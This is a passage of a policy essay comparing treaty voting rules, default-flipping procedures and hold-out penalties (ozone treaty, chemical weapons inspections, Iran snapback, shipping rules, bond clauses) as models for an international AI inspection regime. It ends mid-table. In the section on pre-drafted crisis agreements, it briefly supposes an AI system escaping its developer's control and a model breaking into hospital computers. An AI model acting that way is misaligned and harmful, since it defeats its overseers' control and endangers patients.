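### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets the parties adjust the timetable for phasing out chemicals the treaty already covers. They must try for consensus first. If that fails, two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

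An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party, even one that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties are notified. No parliament has to ratify it. In 2007 the parties used this procedure to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of chemicals common in refrigeration, by about ten years.

The parties gave up their vetoes only over numbers and dates. Adding a new chemical to the treaty still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties agreed in Kigali in October 2016 to add HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, but that amendment didn't enter into force until January 2019.

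The same split could work for AI inspections. Each member would keep a veto over access to its secrets, while a two-thirds vote would set how large a data centre must be to qualify for inspection. Under a six-month rule, the size threshold could roughly keep up with the technology. An amendment that took as long as Kigali's would take effect several generations of models too late.

The ozone treaty doesn't clearly show that the voting rule worked, though. The parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, and they had other reasons to agree. Industry was developing substitutes for the banned chemicals, and a special fund paid developing countries' additional costs. The possibility of a vote may have made hold-outs more reasonable, as in the inspection-days example, but its effect is hard to separate from the fund's.

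### Double majorities

Under a double majority, a proposal has to win in two groups or by two measures. The Montreal Protocol uses one for its fallback vote, as does the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in developing countries. The fund's founding instrument requires a formal vote to reach 60% of the participating countries and 60% of total contributions. This prevents the poorer countries from spending the donors' money without substantial donor support, and the donors from running the fund alone. The fund's council normally works by consensus, so its double majority is also mostly a fallback.

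The International Coffee Organization has a similar rule for exporters and importers. Its council tries for consensus, but if that fails, it can decide with the support of 70% of the exporting members and 70% of the importing members present and voting.

A double majority can let a very small minority block a decision, because either group can stop it. If ten coffee importers vote, four of them can defeat a proposal that every exporter supports. The International Seabed Authority divides its 36-member council into four chambers. An important decision needs two thirds of the votes cast, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three of the chambers have four members each, so three of the 36 states can block a decision.

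For AI, much depends on who belongs to the smaller group. Suppose the council of ten has three leading developers and seven other states, and a proposal needs a majority in both groups. No single developer has a veto, since the other two can outvote it. But if the developers' group contains only the United States and China, a majority requires both, so each has a veto again. Adding a third serious developer would do more to curb hold-outs than changing the percentages.

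### Consensus minus one

In January 1992, the states of what is now the OSCE, a European security organization, adopted a document in Prague that lets them act without a member state's consent in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of that state's commitments. Diplomats call this consensus minus one. In July 1992, the other states used it to suspend Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

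The rule removes the offender's veto but leaves every other member's in place. If the council of ten excludes H from the vote, the decision needs the votes of all nine remaining members, so a single ally of H can block it. No other member was willing to block Yugoslavia's suspension. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory, could have blocked any such step against Russia. Russia still has its seat in the OSCE and its veto over the budget.

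The EU has had the same problem. Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, a state can lose its voting rights only after the leaders of all the other member states agree that it is seriously and persistently breaching the EU's values. One ally willing to veto that finding can therefore protect an offending state. When Poland and Hungary both faced proceedings, Hungary's government promised to veto any finding against Poland.

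The Prague rule also covers only political steps outside the offender's territory, so the OSCE couldn't use it to send inspectors. The OSCE's Moscow Mechanism of 1991 comes closer. It lets ten states start an expert inquiry into a serious human rights problem in another state, which can't veto it. By the formula above, 48 of the 57 participating states would have to hold back to prevent an inquiry. In March 2022, 45 states used the mechanism, with Ukraine's support, to investigate abuses in Russia's war. The experts couldn't force Russia to let them in or answer their questions, but they published their findings within weeks, even though Russia can block almost everything else the OSCE does.

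The Moscow Mechanism seems the better model for an AI inspectorate, at least for opening an inquiry. Ten willing states out of 57 can open one, even if the offender has several allies. Consensus minus one works only against a state with almost no allies, and no leading AI developer is likely to be that isolated.

### When a member has to sit out the vote

The UN Charter has an older version of this idea. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on Security Council decisions under Chapter VI, which deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes, so a permanent member that is a party to the dispute cannot veto those decisions.

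Permanent members have mostly ignored the requirement that parties to a dispute abstain. Scholars usually cite Argentina as the last state to have clearly followed it. In 1960, as an elected member, Argentina didn't vote on its own complaint that Israel had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Norway objected that Russia should have abstained, but the veto stood.

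The rule has two large gaps. It doesn't apply to enforcement measures such as sanctions, which fall under Chapter VII of the Charter. The Charter also doesn't say who decides whether a conflict is a dispute, whether a member is a party to it and whether the draft falls under Chapter VI, so in practice the member concerned can vote.

An AI treaty could avoid the second gap by tying the exclusion to a plain fact. For instance, a state could lose its vote on whether to inspect a data centre on its own territory, without anyone having to find that it had done something wrong. Hungary lost its vote in the European Peace Facility in a similar way, because the rules tied voting to contributions.

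Having interested members sit out a vote works for decisions about one member but poorly for general ones. Every state with data centres has an interest in the inspectors' budget and in the threshold for inspections. If all of them had to sit out those votes, states with nothing to inspect would run the inspectorate, and the leading developers would not join on those terms. But if these states keep their votes, H could still block the inspectors' funding, even if it had no say over any single visit.

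### Changing the rule once it exists

Adopting any of these rules in a consensus body usually requires consensus too. For example, 132 WTO members, or 80% of the membership, want to fill the vacancies in its broken appeals system. That is far more than the WTO's ordinary fallback vote would require, but that vote applies only where the rules don't provide otherwise, and the rules on dispute settlement require consensus. Changing those rules also takes consensus, under Article X of the WTO agreement. Any change to the general voting rule in Article IX takes effect only if every member accepts it.

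The 132 might get round this by adopting a binding interpretation of the agreements. That takes three quarters of the members, or 125 out of 166, so they have enough votes to declare that the duty to fill vacancies overrides a single objection. But South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) notes that members may not use interpretations to undermine the amendment rules. An interpretation that replaced consensus with voting would look very much like an amendment, and the United States would certainly argue that it was one.

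EU leaders can move some subjects from unanimity to qualified majority voting without a new treaty, under a clause that was meant to make such changes easier. But all the leaders have to agree, and any national parliament can stop the change within six months.

A member that benefits from its veto has no reason to give it up without compensation. If H expects to extract concessions worth 12 over the next few years, it will want at least 12 for agreeing to majority voting, so the others gain nothing by making the deal. A state is much easier to persuade when it doesn't know whether it will be blocking decisions or having its own proposals blocked. Governments are most likely to face that uncertainty when they are founding an organisation, or just after an upheaval such as the end of the Cold War, when the OSCE states accepted consensus minus one.

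Founders can also decide which parts of a treaty will be easy to change later. Article XIV of the draft AI treaty published alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a majority of the executive council change specific definitions and methods of implementation, but would require a formal amendment to change the voting procedures.

Agreeing on a voting rule for AI is difficult because the leading developers can already guess who will want to block decisions. In any negotiation over a new inspectorate, the United States and China would expect other states to outvote them on access to their laboratories, so they would bargain over the voting rule as hard as over the inspections. Smaller states have more reason to settle the rule early, before one of them gains a lead worth protecting.

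## Changing what happens when members do not agree

A veto protects whatever applies when members can't agree. The council of ten has no inspections today, so H can block them by objecting. Suppose instead that the founding treaty required a yearly inspection of every large data centre unless all ten members agreed to cancel it. H would then need the other nine governments to join it in cancelling a visit, and any one of them could refuse. Both versions require unanimity, but changing the default moves the useful veto from H to the other nine.

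This may suit founders who can't persuade anyone to give up a veto outright. Governments have tried it in at least four fields.

| Procedure | Who sets it off | Time to stop it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO panel ruling | The panel, by issuing its report | 60 days | The ruling takes effect |
| Challenge inspection for chemical weapons | Any party to the treaty | 12 hours | Inspectors go in |
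| Snapback of UN sanctions on Iran (expired in 2025) | Any state still in the 2015 nuclear deal | 30 days | The old sanctions return |
| Tacit acceptance of shipping rules | Two thirds of the parties voting | At least ten months | The new rules become binding |

### Reverse consensus in trade disputes

Under the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, a panel's report on a trade dispute took effect only by consensus. In practice, a dissatisfied party, such as the government that lost, could block it, as Palmeter and Mavroidis (2012) explain in *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*. During reform talks in 1988, the European Economic Community admitted that this might seem "illogical", according to *Arrested Norm Development*.

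The WTO's founders kept consensus as the general rule for decisions on disputes, but reversed it where a loser would most want to object. A government that asks for a panel a second time gets one unless every member present agrees to refuse. The panel's report takes effect within 60 days of circulation unless a party appeals or everyone agrees to reject it, and an appeal ruling takes effect within 30 days unless everyone agrees to reject it. If the loser still doesn't comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate with trade restrictions, and members can refuse that permission only by consensus.

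In each case "everyone" includes the government that brought the complaint. It has no reason to help reject a ruling it has just won, so adoption of the ruling is close to automatic.

Reverse consensus protects only the decisions it covers. The United States could empty the Appellate Body because appointments to it still required ordinary consensus. An AI treaty that used reverse consensus would need a safe default for everything the inspectorate depends on. For example, a director could stay in office until the members agreed on a successor, and last year's budget could continue, adjusted for inflation, until they agreed on a new one.

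Automatic rulings also make mistakes harder to correct. Under the GATT, the losing party could veto a ruling, which gave some crude protection against bad ones. WTO members can in theory correct the judges by adopting an interpretation or amending the rules. *Arrested Norm Development* examines why this has failed in practice. The American complaints about judges inventing obligations are partly about having no way to overrule them, so the strength of reverse consensus may have helped provoke the blockage.

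### Inspections that go ahead unless the council stops them

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same idea to inspections. Under Article IX, any party that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The inspected state has already accepted a duty to let the inspectors in.

The requesting state sends its request simultaneously to the Director-General, who runs the inspectorate, and to the Executive Council of 41 governments. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing immediately. The inspected state must receive the request at least 12 hours before the team arrives at its border.

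The Council also has 12 hours in which three quarters of all its members can vote to stop the inspection if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.

Blocking the inspection takes three quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and any nine of them can save the inspection by voting for it, abstaining or not responding. Many ambassadors would struggle to get instructions from their capitals within 12 hours, and any who don't vote as a result make the inspection more likely to go ahead. According to *Executive Council*, a page on the website of the OPCW, which runs the inspections, the Council generally works by consensus in practice. Its members are therefore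 rarely likely to muster 31 votes against an inspection in so short a time.

The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 uses the opposite default. An inspection needs 30 votes in favour from a 51-member council, which has four days to decide. Any 22 members can therefore block an inspection, even by abstaining. If 40% of a council's members wanted an inspection, 20% opposed it and the rest abstained, it would go ahead under the chemical weapons rule but not under the test ban rule.

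Neither rule has had a real test. The test ban treaty isn't in force, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it haven't done so. The chemical weapons treaty has been in force since 1997, and no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection.

This isn't for lack of suspicion, since the United States has accused other parties of violations and Cuba has accused the United States. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), an American law journal article, argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target.

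An accuser takes several risks that an easier vote does not reduce. It may have to reveal how it learned about a site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence has gone, the accused can claim to have been cleared. The accused can also request an inspection of the accuser in return. The treaty adds a small risk, since the Council reviews each request afterwards and can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs if the request was abusive.

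Challenge inspections may deter some violations without ever being requested. But a government planning a violation can also see that nobody has used the procedure in almost thirty years. An AI treaty could avoid some of the reluctance to request inspections by having inspectors choose some sites at random, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

Secrets are also easier to protect in chemical weapons inspections than in AI inspections. The inspected state can protect equipment and data unrelated to the treaty and show in other ways that it complies. Inspectors mostly don't need a chemical company's recipes to determine whether it makes nerve gas, but an AI company's model weights may be the best evidence of what its model can do. The same protection could work when inspectors only count chips or measure electricity use, but it would be much harder to apply when they test the model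 itself.

### Snapback

Snapback is the only one of these designs that governments built to get round the Security Council's vetoes. The Council had imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. In a 2015 deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the EU, Iran accepted limits and monitoring in return for relief from those sanctions. In Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025), Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains that the negotiators added snapback so that no permanent member could veto sanctions if Iran later broke the deal.

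Security Council resolution 2231 had the Council vote on continuing sanctions relief instead of on restoring sanctions. A participant in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, but one that opposed them could not use its veto to stop their return.

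Only participants in the deal could start the process, and any one of them could do so alone. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to use snapback in 2020, but the Council's president refused to proceed because the United States no longer qualified as a participant.

Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019 and had suspended cooperation with international inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The three governments also had a deadline, since the snapback clause would expire on 18 October. They offered to extend that deadline by six months if Iran resumed talks, let inspectors work again and addressed concerns about its enriched uranium.

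Iran signed an agreement with the inspectors on 9 September, but the three governments did not consider this enough. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to continue the relief by nine votes to four, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal's timetable by six months failed by the same vote, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records. The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as back in force since 27 September.

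Nobody needed a veto, because a resolution requires nine votes in favour and each of these got four. The default still decided the result. If the question had been whether to impose new sanctions, the nine governments would have had exactly enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution.

### The dispute over whether snapback happened

After the second vote, Russia's representative told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Russia, China and Iran say that resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and that the sanctions ended for good.

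*UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) sets out three main arguments made by opponents of the European governments' use of the penalties in the Iran nuclear deal. Two of them concern the governments' own conduct. Opponents accuse them of negotiating in bad faith, since Iran had reached an agreement with the inspectors. They also argue that governments that had failed to deliver the deal's economic benefits could not use its penalties. The International Court of Justice has generally been wary of this second argument, known as the clean hands doctrine.

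Their argument about procedure seems stronger. The 2015 deal required a complaint to go through a joint commission, then foreign ministers and possibly an advisory board, before a government could turn to the Security Council. The Europeans began this process in 2020, but the commission never met on the complaint and the later steps didn't happen. Sedehi notes that the Europeans had once raised the same objection when Iran reduced its commitments without completing the process.

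Britain replies that resolution 2231 required only a notification from a participant that believed there was serious non-performance. *Snapback*, from the London defence institute RUSI, agrees that the three governments were fully within their rights, and points out that Iran, Russia and China had all accepted the mechanism. The wording of the resolution favours the Europeans, but the deal was attached to it, which gives the other side some basis for its case. The drafters could have avoided much of the dispute by stating whether a government had to complete the earlier steps and who would decide if it had.

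Even a perfect clause might not have been enough, because the restored sanctions depend on bodies in which Russia and China still have vetoes. The Council's sanctions committee decides by consensus. Its chair proposes a decision, and any member can block it by objecting within ten days. The committee can't even adopt an agenda if a member objects.

By September 2026 the committee still had no chair. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of* (2026) reports that China and Russia had also rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions. On 17 September they vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it. The committee still exists because it has no expiry date, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, but it can't do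 any work.

The other members could at least discuss the problem. Russia and China tried to block Council meetings on the committee in March and June 2026 but lost both votes 11 to 2, because permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions. At the June meeting, Liberia proposed that the UN Secretariat provide temporary reports to fill the gap, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

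Governments that accept the sanctions can still enforce them, and Britain insists that they bind every UN member. Before the sanctions returned, Davenport warned that Russia and China might not comply and that the Council has little leverage to make states carry out its decisions. Snapback removed the veto over restoring the sanctions, but they still need states' cooperation to work.

It was also hard to use gradually. A participant had to restore either none of the old sanctions or all of them, including a demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Iran had threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in response. This may help explain why the Europeans waited six years after Iran's violations began. For an AI treaty, automatic penalties that start small and escalate might be more credible. A member that refused an inspection could first lose its vote on the inspectorate's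 budget, then access to shared research, and only later its supply of advanced chips.

### Silence as acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses tacit acceptance when governments amend a treaty. Under MARPOL, its main treaty on pollution from ships, a party that never replies to a proposed amendment is treated as having accepted it. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, a party can block an amendment by never replying.

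Two thirds of the parties voting must adopt an amendment to the treaty's technical rules, and they set a deadline for objections at least ten months away. The amendment fails only if, by then, a third of all parties object, or parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline. A single party that objects can stay outside the amendment but can't stop it from applying to the others.

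The tonnage limit works like weighted voting. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register well over a third of the world's tonnage, so they would need only a few other states with large fleets to defeat an amendment. Tacit acceptance therefore reduces the power of slow parliaments but leaves considerable power with the states where ships are registered.

In April 2025 the IMO's members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would make ships pay for greenhouse gas emissions above a limit, and they planned to adopt it in October. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that the United States threatened tariffs and port taxes against the plan. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports threats of sanctions and visa restrictions against the plan's supporters. On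 17 October the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

The amendment never reached the stage at which members' silence would have counted in its favor. Opponents needed only a simple majority to adjourn, while supporters would have needed two thirds to adopt it, or 71 votes if the same 106 states had voted. Many governments that hadn't declared a position voted for the delay, which let them avoid both a climate vote and a quarrel with Washington.

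The possibility of later objections also weakened the supporters. The Maritime Executive reports that they realised they might not win with enough authority, and notes that states with large fleets could overturn a decision afterwards. After a narrow win, supporters would have faced ten more months of American pressure on those states.

At a session that ended on 1 May 2026, the members agreed to more talks. MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026) reports a campaign group's account of a week of American delaying tactics. By September, observers thought at least two thirds of states supported a central system for pricing emissions, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*. But states that supported the principle might not vote for a specific text, and governments still disagreed about fuel targets and who should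 get the money.

The members did not settle those disputes in five days of talks in late November. They then let their regular meeting run into 4 December, the day they had set aside to resume the adoption session. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reports that adoption must now wait until October 2027, and that a weaker alternative would first need approval in April.

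PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) puts the time between adoption and entry into force at 16 months. The rules could have applied from February 2027 if members had adopted them in October 2025. Adopting them in October 2027 would delay that to February 2029 at the earliest.

This shows that a powerful state can use threats before the vote that makes acceptance the default. It isn't a failure of the tacit acceptance rule, because the United States has only one vote in the IMO and no veto. For AI, tacit acceptance looks most useful for the routine updates that follow a political agreement. For example, an inspectorate could propose a new threshold for data centres every six months, which would apply unless a third of the members objected within 60 days. Tacit acceptance would do little to get a reluctant developer to accept inspections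 in the first place. If a member could opt out of an update by objecting, the leading developer might also escape the most important rule.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date can let an objector end an arrangement by blocking its renewal, as Russia did with the North Korea panel. Founders might accept that risk because H might not sign a permanent agreement.

Suppose the others pay H enough to leave it 2 a year better off if the inspectors behave properly. H thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the inspectors will pass its secrets to rivals, which would leave it 11 a year worse off. Over ten years, H's expected gain is 16 and its expected loss is 22 (ignoring any discount for later years), so it would refuse a permanent agreement. If H could end the inspections after two years by refusing to renew them, its expected loss would fall to 4.4, and the agreement would be worth 11.6 to it.

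The other nine would pay for this later. Even if the inspectors behaved perfectly, H could demand more money at each renewal.

Founders could instead put the expiry date on the concession. H might get a three-year exemption from inspection for its two most sensitive sites, and the exemption would then end unless eight of the ten members voted to extend it. If the members couldn't agree, the inspectors would gain access, so H would have to persuade the others rather than wait. H will expect this and may ask for more at the start, but it might also hope that three years will be long enough to develop a safer way of inspecting the sites.

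The snapback clause shows the problem with putting an expiry date on a means of enforcement. As October 2025 approached, the European governments had to either use the clause or let it lapse. Iran could hope to outlast it, and the Europeans had less time to test whether Iran's new agreement with the inspectors would work. A rolling term, extended automatically until a large majority voted to end it, would have avoided that deadline. But Iran had wanted the Council to close its nuclear file after ten years, so it would probably have asked for something in return.

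### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Governments might accept a different default for emergencies even if they refuse one for ordinary times. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), proposes drafting AI agreements now and keeping them ready for a crisis. Negotiators would settle an agreement's scope, main obligations and enforcement methods in advance. They would write it in separate parts so that governments could choose the ones that fitted the emergency.

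The paper's precedent is the Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty. A US-led draft was ready years before governments agreed to act in 2016. Having that draft probably saved time once they were willing.

Drafting a treaty in advance does not change the default, however. After an accident, H could still refuse to sign without penalty. The draft helps because public anger may make refusal politically damaging for only a few months, which is too short to negotiate a treaty from scratch. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that using the draft would still depend on political will at the time.

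Their proposal for automatic triggers goes further. Governments would agree on red lines in advance, and crossing one would start a set procedure, such as reporting threats involving AI-designed biological weapons. International organisations could also prepare emergency procedures within their existing powers. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to a market shock caused by AI without waiting for a new treaty.

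In the most clearly automatic part of their proposal, Wilkinson and colleagues want national governments to adopt emergency powers that start under defined conditions and let officials demand data or temporarily restrict AI operations, subject to courts and public scrutiny. No foreign government could veto these measures, but each country would rely on the others to pass such laws and use them against their own companies.

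Somebody also has to decide whether the trigger conditions have been met. If the council must agree by consensus that H crossed a red line, H can veto that finding. If one member can decide alone, the others may reject the decision, as Russia and China did with snapback. An independent body of experts could decide instead, but its members would need protection from the vetoes over appointments and budgets that disabled other oversight organs. Simple, measurable conditions would leave less to argue about. A treaty could require inspections of any data centre above a given size that its government hadn't registered, or a 72-hour suspension of any model that had broken into a hospital's computers.

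Measurable conditions don't fit every danger. An AI system that seems to have escaped its developer's control might have been hacked or be under a government's direction, and investigators could need months to find out. A leading developer would also worry about false alarms, especially if a rival could fake one. It might accept a trigger that started an inquiry but refuse one that shut down its data centres.

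Wilkinson and colleagues treat the response to COVID-19 as the failure to avoid. The pandemic was global and urgent, but governments argued over its origin, blamed one another and competed for vaccines, while the World Health Organization had no power to enforce a common response. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to produce lasting rules more easily if it harms all the major powers alike and occurs in a field with trusted experts and working institutions. An AI accident that hurt mainly the United States or mainly China could easily fail that test. Governments still disagree about where the virus came from, so a trigger that required agreement on its origin would not yet have taken effect.

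## Raising the price of holding out, or going ahead without the hold-out

If the council of ten can't change its voting rule or its default, the other nine can still make refusing worse for H or consenting better, or they can write their own agreement without H.

The two approaches often have to be combined. In a consensus body, H can veto any penalty, so the nine can only threaten it with penalties that don't need its consent. Usually that means first bringing an agreement into force without H, then using that agreement to pressure H.

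### Trade limits and payments in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Its parties may not import the controlled chemicals from states outside the treaty, as International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* explains, and they later had to stop exporting to those states too. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) describes such rules as common in environmental treaties, often with an exception for outsiders that meet the treaty's requirements without joining. According to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the trade rule was also meant to keep companies from moving their factories to countries that hadn't joined.

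Suppose the nine have an inspection treaty and H stays outside. As in the earlier payoff example, H gets 3 from their inspections and would get −2 if it joined. If each member that stops trading with H lowers H's payoff by 1, five members leave H indifferent and a sixth makes it want to join, because staying out is then worth 3 − 6 = −3. A trade restriction therefore puts little pressure on a holdout while the treaty has few members, and more as membership grows. The ozone treaty started large, because it could enter into force only once at least eleven states had ratified it and those states accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals.

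A payment makes joining more attractive to H. Without trade restrictions, the nine would have to pay H more than 5 to bring it in. If restrictions already cost H 3, any payment above 2 is enough.

During the ozone negotiations, governments worried whether developing countries could afford to comply, according to WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to cover poorer members' additional costs, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since paid out more than $4 billion. Developing countries also got ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals.

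Every UN member now belongs to the treaty, and the parties have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and refrigerators, is the usual example of a state that joined partly because of the trade rules. But the effect of those rules is hard to separate from that of the fund and the new substitutes, and the parties never had to keep up a long boycott of a major economy.

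They could also do without the outsiders' chemicals. A trade restriction is only credible if the states imposing it can bear their own losses, and with frontier AI those states may be the ones that depend on the hold-out. If H makes the best models and most of the world relies on its cloud services, the nine would hurt themselves more than H by cutting it off.

### Binding the minority of bondholders

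When a government can't pay its debts, it may ask its bondholders to accept less than it owes them. A creditor that refuses can benefit when the others accept, since the government can then afford to pay the hold-out in full. After Greece's 2012 restructuring, hold-outs with €6.4 billion of foreign-law bonds got all their money, while the creditors who took part lost 59% to 65% in present value.

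A collective action clause in a bond lets a supermajority of holders change the payment terms for all of them. The IMF's *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025) describes three ways of voting. Suppose a country has ten series of bonds worth $500 million each.

| How creditors vote | Support needed | What a hold-out has to own |
|---|---|---|
| Each series separately | 75% of that series | Just over $125 million to keep one series out |
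| Pooled, with a check on each series | Two thirds of the total and half of each series | About $250 million to keep one series out |
| Pooled, with a single count | 75% of the total | Just over $1.25 billion to stop the deal |

The single count makes holding out hardest. In return, the government must make all creditors the same offer, so that a majority can't vote itself better terms at the minority's expense.

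In *Restructuring sovereign bonds*, Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch (2020) studied 23 restructurings since 1994 and found that the share of creditors holding out varied widely. They concluded that voting on each bond series separately fails to prevent hold-outs and that only the strongest collective action clauses are likely to work, according to Central Banking's *Sovereign debt needs strong collective action clauses*.

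The record since then is better. Suriname, Ghana, Zambia, Ukraine and Sri Lanka have all restructured their international bonds with the help of these clauses, and creditors holding between 92% and 99% of the bonds consented in almost every vote. The exception was one Sri Lankan series, where the vote fell short of 75%. One bank, which held about $250 million of those bonds, had stayed out of the negotiations and sued for payment. Suriname and Zambia won consent separately for each series, and no government has yet used the single count.

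High consent doesn't show that the clauses worked, because creditors may have just liked the offers. The same countries' loans offer a comparison. Loan contracts still generally require every lender's consent to new payment terms, and by September 2025 Ghana, Sri Lanka, Suriname and Zambia had not settled with all their lenders, though they had finished with nearly all their bondholders. The comparison is imperfect because the lenders were a more varied group and often couldn't see one another's terms. The clauses also didn't make restructuring quick overall. The eight cases the IMF reviewed took 2.5 years on average, against 1.1 years for the previous group, partly because more of these countries had already defaulted and because private creditors had to wait for governments to agree first.

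Investors seem willing to give up their veto for little in return. Of the international bonds that governments issued between June 2020 and June 2025, 98% by value had the stronger clauses, and the IMF cites research that found no sign that governments paid more to borrow because of the clauses. An investor buying a new bond doesn't know whether it will one day be the hold-out or one of the creditors that lose money to a hold-out, whereas the leading AI developers can already guess which side they would be on.

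A bigger obstacle to copying the clause is that an outvoted AI developer may have to act for the decision to take effect. New bond terms replace the old ones without any action by an outvoted bondholder, and a court in New York or London will apply them, but no court can make an AI developer admit inspectors. The clause would transfer best to resources that the other members hold themselves, such as a shared fund or a common stock of computing power, because a vote can change what H is entitled to without any action by H.

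### Taking away a vote

A body can also penalize refusal by suspending a member's vote. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state that owes two full years' contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly decides that the state couldn't help falling behind. Iran lost its vote this way in January 2022 and got it back within weeks, after South Korea paid the UN about $18 million from Iranian money frozen in South Korean banks.

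The penalty was harder to apply to a great power. In 1964 the Soviet Union, which refused to pay for peacekeeping missions it considered unlawful, passed the two-year limit. The United States wanted the Assembly to apply Article 19, but other members feared that the Soviet Union would walk out. To avoid the question of who could vote, the Assembly got through the session almost without voting, so for several months the penalty hurt the Assembly more than the Soviet Union. The United States gave in in 1965.

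Suspension would matter more under consensus than it does in the Assembly, because the suspended member would lose a veto instead of one vote in 193. That also makes suspension harder to impose. An automatic trigger, such as unpaid dues, at least avoids a decision that H or an ally could block.

### Debating a veto in the General Assembly

Since April 2022, a veto in the UN Security Council has triggered a debate in the General Assembly. UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) requires the Assembly's president to call a meeting within ten working days, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the subject. The state that cast the veto gets the first place on the list of speakers. It may use that place to explain itself, but it faces no penalty if it doesn't, even though diplomats often describe the resolution as creating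 a duty to explain the veto.

United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), a table updated in August 2026, lists 20 occasions since the resolution when permanent members used the veto. Six went to emergency sessions. The other 14 led to debates, none of which produced a resolution. Russia cast a veto on 12 of the occasions, four times with China, and the United States did so on the other eight.

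That is between four and five occasions a year. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 37 vetoed texts between 2015 and 2024, or fewer than four a year, and finds that the seven in 2024 were the most since 1986. So vetoes have not become rarer. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza would probably have increased the number anyway, and the counts omit any vetoes that governments decided not to cast. But there is no sign of a large deterrent effect, and Britain and France, which might mind the embarrassment most, had stopped using their vetoes more than thirty years earlier.

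Russia's veto of the North Korea sanctions panel went through the full procedure, including a General Assembly debate on 11 April 2024, two weeks after the vote, but the panel still disbanded. UN News' *General Assembly debates Security Council’s rising veto use* (2024) reports that Dmitry Polyansky, then Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, called the veto the organisation's cornerstone that month and dismissed the resolution as self-promotion.

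Asking a state to explain itself can work when the state is merely negligent. By 1996 a committee under the ozone treaty had invited 16 parties that repeatedly failed to report their data to explain why. Four didn't cooperate, but half of those the committee questioned brought some data or sent it shortly before the meeting. None of them had a strong interest in keeping its figures secret, whereas a permanent member that casts a veto has usually already decided to accept the criticism.

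A duty to give reasons might still be useful in an AI body because it would tell the other members why a government objects. A government that has publicly stated its objection will also find it more awkward to switch to a new one after the others have dealt with the first.

### Treaties made somewhere else

Governments have four times finished a weapons treaty elsewhere after a consensus body failed to deliver it.

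| Treaty | What went wrong | How states adopted it | Ratifications needed | In force |
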